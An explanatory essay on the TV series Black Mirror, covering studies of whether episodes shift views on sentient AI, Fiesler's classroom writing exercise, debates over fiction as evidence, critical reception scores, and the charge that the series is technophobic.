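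### Does watching an episode change people's views?

In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Brandt randomly assigned 102 American college students to watch one of three clips of Greta's story from "White Christmas." The shortest, about four and a half minutes long, showed the copy of Greta learning what she is. A ten-minute clip added her training by Matt, and a twelve-minute clip also showed her at work. The students then rated their sympathy for the character and their concern for her welfare, each on a four-point scale, and Brandt averaged the two ratings.

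Students who saw the longest clip were significantly more concerned about her than those who saw the shortest (p = 0.02). Clip length made no difference to their general views about sentient AI or to how likely they thought it was that sentient AI would ever exist. Across all groups, students tended to agree that a sentient AI "deserves not to be treated cruelly" (4.5 out of 6 on average) and leaned against letting humans own one (3.1).

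Seeing more of Greta's story seems to have made students more sympathetic to her and had no other effect, though even the increase in sympathy is uncertain. Brandt published the report himself, and his students were 19 on average. Every group watched a clip, so he can't say whether seeing any clip changes people's minds. He also removed 67 of the 169 participants because their answers were incomplete, and he doesn't report which clips they had been assigned. If the students who found the copy's predicament silly were more likely to give up during the longer clips, those who remained would look more sympathetic even if the extra scenes had no effect.

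### The Black Mirror Writers Room

Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has students write episodes instead of only watching them. Her exercise, the Black Mirror Writers Room, teaches ethical speculation, which means imagining the future harms of a technology in order to prevent them. She put the slides online, and dozens of instructors have used them. The standard version goes like this:

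1. The instructor compares some episodes with recent controversies, so that students who haven't seen the series can follow.
2. Small groups each choose a technology or a problem, such as misinformation or biased algorithms.
3. Each group works through questions about where the technology might be in future, what harm it could do, and whose story would make the best warning.
4. The group writes a short blurb for its episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix listing.
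5. The groups present their episodes and discuss a "Light Mirror", a version of the future in which people have acted to prevent the harm.

The last step matters because it moves students from discussing a plot to considering a decision that somebody could make differently. Without it, a class could enjoy the discussion but spend the whole hour on pessimism.

For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (2022), Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the exercise or one like it. Some of the students' plots were quite plausible. In one, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact fails an interview with an AI system, which then keeps him out of every other job. In another, a medical app has replaced doctors and doesn't recognise a pandemic.

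The instructors described the exercise as fun, and several said it let students combine ideas from across the course. It also suited teachers of technical subjects. One machine learning instructor was happy to explain algorithms but reluctant to lecture about ethics, and the exercise got students thinking about ethics without a lecture.

Some instructors, however, wanted more background in ethics before leading a discussion. Students who didn't know the series, or hadn't read much science fiction in English, needed more help. One instructor worried about asking a class to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some of the students might have lived with it. Another had worked as a designer with colleagues who, when asked to imagine a user, nearly always imagined someone white and middle class. Klassen and Fiesler found some support for this concern, as instructors recalled plenty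 of stories about class inequality and several involving gender, but none about race.

The study can't show that the exercise works. Klassen and Fiesler recruited mainly people who had publicly said they used it, and these people were likely to be enthusiasts. The researchers also didn't test what any student had learned, and they acknowledge that it would be a stretch to expect one session to have a deep or permanent effect.

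The closest thing to a later evaluation is *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different exercise. In it, 45 undergraduates discussed a smart-lens scenario based on *Black Mirror* in groups that included AI participants with different ethical outlooks. An AI moderator led them through four stages: listing the people affected, writing reviews of the product in an assigned role, identifying problems, and proposing solutions. Seo and colleagues report a positive influence on ethical sensitivity. But they evaluated the software and the structured discussion, so their result doesn't show whether writing an episode, as in Fiesler's exercise, helps.

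They also argue that many ethics courses rely on rare and extreme disasters, so students have trouble connecting ethics with the ordinary decisions they will make at work. This criticism could apply to the Writers Room, since a series that specialises in worst cases could easily encourage the same problem. The job interview story suggests that it doesn't have to, because a firm could make that mistake without anyone noticing.

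Some teachers use real cases instead. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a classroom trial of the database, which catalogues harms that AI has caused. It also notes that little research examines whether case studies in engineering ethics achieve their aims, so the lack of evidence for the Writers Room is fairly typical of the field.

### Whether fiction can be evidence

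In a 2007 essay about generalising from fictional evidence, four years before *Black Mirror* began, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, explained why it matters whether an example really happened. His examples included *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which people bring up in discussions of AI as if they were past cases to learn from. An author chooses events because they make a good story, so they carry no information about what is likely. The writer of "The Entire History of You" could have had the memory implant save Liam's marriage. Vivid detail adds to the problem because it makes a story more convincing, even though every added detail makes the whole less probable.

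Fiction can suggest a hypothesis without providing evidence for it. Someone who has watched Liam replay his wife's conversations might suspect that perfect records make couples argue more, then study real couples to find out. Klassen and Fiesler similarly defend their exercise as a way to help students think through possibilities they can't predict.

The reply is right, but Yudkowsky had anticipated part of it. He argued that people who start from a film tend to stay close to it. They ask whether AI will turn out like the Terminator, and may never consider dangers that no scriptwriter has thought of. Daniel's talk shows how this could happen even with a careful speaker. He warned that people underestimate risks when no example comes easily to mind. By the same reasoning, an audience that has just heard about Greta may overestimate the risk of a future like hers.

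Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose getting evidence by systematically turning science-fiction stories into experiments. Researchers would put present-day volunteers into simulations of a future technology, vary one feature at a time, and measure what people do as well as what they say. Their main example is their own work on driverless cars, which they began before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. Their surveys asked whom a car should save when a crash is unavoidable. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy cars that put the passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world.

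Another line of research bears more directly on "White Christmas". In repeated games where both players gain by cooperating, people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other humans, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This is better evidence than the episode of how people might treat a copy like Greta, though it doesn't prove that they would treat her as her owner does.

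Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main weakness is its uncertain match to the real world. Any experiment can have this problem, but it is worse here because the world being studied doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Volunteers may also be bad at imagining how they would feel about a technology they have never used. The problem is smallest when an early version is already on sale. For example, researchers could lend wearable cameras to randomly chosen couples for a few months and compare how often they and other couples argue. Digital copies are much harder to test, because an experiment can show how people treat something that begs them to stop but not whether it feels anything.

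## Reception, and the charge that the series is technophobic or shallow

Critics have mostly liked *Black Mirror*, and they liked the first series best. Of the review sites, Rotten Tomatoes gives the percentage of critics who were broadly positive about each series, and Metacritic converts reviews into marks out of 100 and averages them.

| Release | Year | Positive reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Average mark (Metacritic) |
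|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 2011 | 98% | 89 |
| Series 2 | 2013 | 87% | – |
| "White Christmas" | 2014 | 90% | – |
| Series 3 | 2016 | 86% | 82 |
| Series 4 | 2017 | 85% | 72 |
| *Bandersnatch* | 2018 | 74% | 61 |
| Series 5 | 2019 | 66% | 66 |
| Series 6 | 2023 | 77% | 68 |
| Series 7 | 2025 | 85% | 74 |

The percentages show what share of critics liked a series, not how much they liked it. Series 3 and 4 are one point apart on Rotten Tomatoes but ten apart on Metacritic. "Common People", the first episode of the seventh series, got positive reviews from eight out of ten critics, but the average rating was only 5.6 out of 10. The first series' score of 89 is based on only four reviews.

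On both sites, the low point came in 2018 and 2019. The consensus on Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 5* page, which summarises 149 reviews, was that the three new episodes never matched the heights or surprises of earlier ones. Kathryn VanArendonk of Vulture called them "a mess". In 2025 the site's summary of 114 reviews of *Season 7* was favourable, citing "a superb return to form" and more hopeful stories. That season's first episode ends with a man smothering his wife, but "hopeful" does suit some of the others. The recovery was partial. Andy Crump of Salon complained that the programme was recycling its own material, and viewers were less enthusiastic than critics, with 75% of their ratings positive (up from 54% in 2019).

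The programme did best at the Emmys while its reviews were slipping. It won the award for television movie three years running, for "San Junipero" in 2017, "USS Callister" in 2018 and *Bandersnatch* in 2019, according to the Television Academy's *Outstanding Television Movie* list. Some critics objected that an episode of a series shouldn't compete against films. In 2021 the Academy opened its limited series award to anthologies, and *Black Mirror* competed in that category in 2025, when it won none of its ten Emmy nominations.

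### Does technology do the harm?

The charge that *Black Mirror* is technophobic combines the claims that technology itself causes the harm in most episodes, that the stories show little benefit or remedy, and that watching them makes people more hostile to technology. "San Junipero" and "USS Callister" count against the charge, because both end happily for the digital copies in them.

Brooker wrote "San Junipero" (2016) partly to answer the charge that the series is technophobic. He told the Daily Beast that he wanted to show a hopeful use of technology, to shut up people who thought the show was the work of the Unabomber, who had posted bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Yorkie and Kelly meet in 1987 in a seaside town that turns out to be a simulation, which old people can visit in young bodies and where the dead can live permanently. In the real world, Yorkie has been paralysed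 for forty years, since she crashed her car at 21 after her parents reacted badly to her coming out. She wants to die and move to the town for good, but her family objects, so Kelly marries her to give the consent she needs. Kelly is also dying and plans to refuse the simulation, as her husband did, because their daughter died before it existed. She eventually changes her mind and joins Yorkie.

The harm in this story comes from a car accident and the parents' prejudice, and the simulation gives Yorkie the only adult life she gets to enjoy. Brooker and Jones developed it from the digital copies in "White Christmas", so the same basic invention produces a slave in one episode and a happy marriage in the other. The outcomes differ because someone else owns and controls Greta's copy, while Yorkie chooses to move into the simulation. Brooker has said that the couple have "the happiest ending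 imaginable", though one could still doubt that the woman in the simulation is really Yorkie.

"Hang the DJ" (2017) seems at first a much more typical episode. Amy and Frank live in a walled community where a talking disc called Coach assigns everyone a series of partners, each for a fixed period, until it has enough data to choose a partner for life. Coach gives them twelve hours together, and they get on well, but it then pairs Frank for a year with a woman who can't stand him, and Amy for nine months with a man whose loud breathing annoys her. After a second spell together and another separation, they decide to escape over the wall, and then discover that they are software. A dating app has run 1,000 simulations of the couple, who rebelled in 998 of them, so it tells the real Amy and Frank that they are a 99.8% match.

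In "Hang the DJ", the dating system that seems to keep Amy and Frank apart turns out to be a way of matching them, or at least the two real people in the bar. Their simulated copies spend years in bad relationships, and Brooker has said that when the system has finished with a pair who didn't rebel, "your reality ends". If copies can suffer, as "White Christmas" assumes, the app creates 2,000 of them and puts them through all this to arrange one date. The episode is a romantic comedy and ends without raising this objection, which a technophobic writer would probably have raised.

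In "Common People" (2025), Amanda, a teacher, collapses with an inoperable brain tumour. A start-up called Rivermind offers to replace the damaged tissue with synthetic tissue that runs from its servers. The operation is free, but the subscription costs $300 a month, which her husband Mike, a welder, agrees to pay. The service then gets worse. Amanda can't leave the coverage area, and she starts reciting advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it. Stopping the advertisements costs another $500 a month. Mike raises the money by humiliating himself on a streaming site, and loses his job after a fight with a colleague who has found the videos. A year later, Amanda sleeps sixteen hours a day. Mike buys her thirty minutes of the most expensive service, and she calmly asks him to end her life when she is "not here", so he smothers her while she is reciting an advertisement.

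Rivermind's technology works, and without it Amanda would have died in the first few minutes of the episode. The harm comes from the company's power to change the terms for a customer who will die if she cancels. Brooker had the idea while listening to a podcast whose host kept interrupting the story to read advertisements, so it did not start from a fear of machines.

Technology is involved in nearly all of the harm in the series, but it seldom explains that harm on its own. KQED's *In Season 4 of Black Mirror, Power Corrupts but Love Still Matters* offers a better account, calling the programme "a multi-part study of power". On this view, the inventions matter because they give people power before anyone has worked out how to use it decently. That fits Greta's owner, Rivermind and the mother in "Arkangel". It also allows for "San Junipero", where a paralysed woman gains power.

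The claim that the series omits both the benefits of technology and remedies for its harms is half right. Most episodes show a benefit, usually in the first ten minutes, because the characters need a reason to buy the device. They show remedies much less often. Characters escape, smash the machine or die, but rarely get the product fixed.

### Brooker's replies

Brooker has rejected the charge for years. Before the third series, he told Mr Porter that some people imagined the programme was the work of "an angry person shaking his fist at the App Store". He said that he used technology "in place of magic". In Numéro Netherlands' *In Conversation with Charlie Brooker*, he called himself "very pro-technology" and mentioned his years as a video game journalist. In Bangkok Post's *Technology is not the enemy*, he said the job would be terrible for someone who hated technology, since so much of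 it consists of designing products. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Netflix's marketing for the seventh series included a playable version of one of these products, Thronglets, the game in "Plaything".

Brooker admits to being anxious. He told Vice that he worries about everything, and held up a teaspoon as an example of something that might gouge his eye out. According to The News Agents' *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror*, AI is now his greatest concern, although he thinks it has great potential. One of his fears is that a computer will someday write better television than he does.

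Brooker's love of gadgets doesn't settle much, since a writer who loves gadgets could still write technophobic stories. His claim about the stories themselves matters more, and he has softened it. In 2014 he said the villain was "never" technology, but in Awards Focus' *Charlie Brooker Breaks Down Black Mirror Season 7*, he said "the tech is usually neutral". The newer claim is easier to defend, because a device for copying someone and putting the copy to work hardly seems neutral, and Rivermind designed its system to interrupt Amanda with advertisements. SlashFilm generally agrees with Brooker but makes an exception of "Smithereens" (2019), about a driver who kidnaps a social media company's employee, and compares it to a very long public information film about texting at the wheel.

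### Do viewers become more hostile to technology?

Surveys of science fiction audiences mostly suggest the opposite. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction and how they felt about two technologies that don't exist yet, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. The survey company used quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. The analysis also controlled for total television viewing, politics, religion and several other differences.

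People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both technologies. For mind uploading, each step up a four-point viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale. Following science and technology news was associated with a slightly larger increase. Science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to expect anyone to develop mind uploading, so they seem to like the idea without being especially convinced that it will happen.

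Researchers in the United States have found the same pattern for AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning. Robots are an exception. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics.

David Kirby, who studies science in films, offers one explanation for the general pattern. He argues that a film can work as a prototype because it shows a large audience what a technology would be like to use, and that even a frightening film can make people excited about the technology. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, increased enthusiasm for developing it. Elon Musk's cheerful comparison of his company's brain implant to an episode of *Black Mirror* would be another example.

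But a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. People who already find mind uploading appealing may watch more science fiction because of it, as the researchers acknowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they choose who reads the story. In 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran one with 75 people who were about to meet Telenoid, a robot with a simplified human shape. Some first read a science fiction story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot and the rest read nothing. The story's readers found the robot less eerie. This is better evidence of cause, although the experiment covered only one short story, one robot and people's reactions within minutes.

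None of this research measured the effect of *Black Mirror*. The 2024 survey asked about science fiction in general, and people who watch *Star Trek* may have very different views from people who watch "Metalhead". Brandt's experiment used clips from "White Christmas", but every student saw one. No published study seems to have compared people who watched an episode with people who didn't, though this would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could show "San Junipero" to one group, "White Christmas" to another and an unrelated drama to a third, then ask all of them about mind uploading that day and again a month later. If only the "White Christmas" group turned against mind uploading, the cause would be particular episodes and not the series as a whole.

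Until someone does this, there is little reason to believe that the programme makes its viewers technophobic, or to be sure that it doesn't.

### "What if phones, but too much"

People who call the series shallow have several complaints. The most famous comes from Daniel Lavery's parody for the website The Toast, which summed up an imaginary episode as "what if phones, but too much". Ten years later, SlashFilm's *Black Mirror Season 7 Review* included its own version of the joke, about a mobile phone that kills you.

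The joke is funny because it fairly describes many of the show's premises, which take something people already do and increase it. But plenty of good stories sound stupid when summarized that briefly, and the better episodes have an idea that the summary leaves out. "Nosedive" could be summarized as "what if likes, but too much", but it is painful to watch because Lacie's efforts to seem pleasant make her unbearable. The joke is a stronger criticism of an episode like "Smithereens", where it is hard to say what the viewer has learned except that phones are distracting.

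Another complaint is that the endings are predictable. Norman Wilner of Now, a Toronto newspaper, called the first three series "rigidly formulaic", with a worst case and a sardonic twist each time, making an exception only for "San Junipero". The criticism is fair for the early episodes, and Brooker had noticed something similar and later made use of it. The ending of "Hang the DJ" would surprise nobody in an ordinary romantic comedy, but it fools people who know they are watching Black Mirror because they assume that Coach must be sinister.

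Sonia Saraiya of Variety objected that "Black Museum" (2017) needs its characters to "be stupid and/or evil". One of the museum's exhibits is the digital copy of a prisoner, whom visitors can electrocute again and again. She has a point, because a story without ordinary people can't show much about what would happen if they got hold of the technology. The objection is much weaker against "Common People". Mike signs up while his wife is dying, on terms he can afford, each later decision makes sense given the one before, and even the saleswoman is only doing her job.

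Chris Taylor, writing for Mashable, argued that people should take the programme as satire rather than prophecy, because it follows "nightmare logic". This is a good answer to the complaint that the plots are far-fetched. No brain implant company would make a schoolteacher recite advertisements to her class, but the exaggeration makes it easier to see what is wrong with paying extra every month to remove advertisements that weren't there when you subscribed. Taylor's argument doesn't help much against Lavery or Wilner, though, because satire can still be obvious. It also means that fans of the series can't use the episodes as forecasts.

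### The missing regulators

The most serious complaint comes from James Hughes and Nir Eisikovits (2026), who devoted an episode of their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, to the series. Hughes is a bioethicist who is enthusiastic about technology, and Eisikovits is a philosopher with Luddite sympathies. In their episode notes, they say that technology is nearly always the villain and that the stories seldom include lawmakers, regulators or people who organise together. They also say that inventions appear from nowhere and that the lesson is always that some individual failed.

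The part about villains is hard to reconcile with their own summary of "Common People" as a story about what would happen if capitalism "enshittified" brain implants. (The word is slang for a company making its service worse to get more money from users.) That makes the villain a business, and Mike's failure is mainly that he isn't rich.

The critics are mostly right, however, that the series leaves out institutions. The exceptions are details in stories about something else. The crew in "USS Callister" organise a mutiny, and "Hated in the Nation" is framed by an official inquiry. In "Arkangel", European governments have already banned the implant, but the mother can't have it removed from her daughter's head. Nobody in "Common People" mentions a health insurer, a consumer protection agency or the other patients, who presumably hate the advertisements too. One viewer on Rotten Tomatoes was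 infuriated that the couple "never once seek alternative recourse".

Episodes have a dramatic reason to leave out legal remedies. Each has about an hour to introduce a new world and show someone's life being ruined in it, and a court case would take up most of that time. Hughes and Eisikovits's notes also list *Years and Years*, a 2019 British drama that has six episodes to follow one family through fifteen years of political and technological change. Still, someone who knows about brain implants only from "Common People" will have a vivid sense of the problem but no idea that it might be solved by price controls, or by a rule that another company must be able to take over the service. The "Light Mirror" step in Fiesler's classroom exercise fills this gap.

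### Does dystopian fiction distort policy?

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who wants developers to be free to experiment without asking permission, thinks the damage goes beyond individual viewers. He argues that grim plots dominate science fiction about AI and robots, and that they encourage politicians to restrict technologies before anyone has shown that they do harm. Part of this argument is strong. Victims of a bad technology make good characters, but episodes don't get made about the people who would have benefited from a banned one, because even those people don't know what they missed. "Common People" is unusual in showing both harm and benefit, since Rivermind harms Amanda but she would have died without it.

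The weaker part of the argument is the step from fiction to law. Viewers would have to become more fearful, which the surveys mostly don't support, and politicians would then have to act on that fear. Even the EU's ban on social scoring has no known connection to "Nosedive", though it looks like a response to the episode.

Defenders of dystopian fiction say that a warning can help prevent what it describes. The novelist David Brin calls such stories "self-preventing prophecies" and includes *Nineteen Eighty-Four* among them. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the tyranny that Orwell may have prevented. A clearer case dates from 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen. The general investigated and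 reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The next year, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

Brooker doesn't want credit for anything like this. In Shepherd's *Charlie Brooker interview* (2019), he said his stories "are not warnings", and Popverse's *Netflix's Black Mirror really isn't the show audiences think it is* quotes him describing them as "me worrying out loud". But *WarGames* could be useful without being right about military computers, as long as it made somebody powerful ask a question that other people could answer. A health minister who watched "Common People" might ask what happens to patients when the company behind their implant runs out of money. The answer is already known from the case of Second Sight, an American company that got into financial trouble in 2020 and stopped supporting the retinal implants of more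 than 350 blind people.
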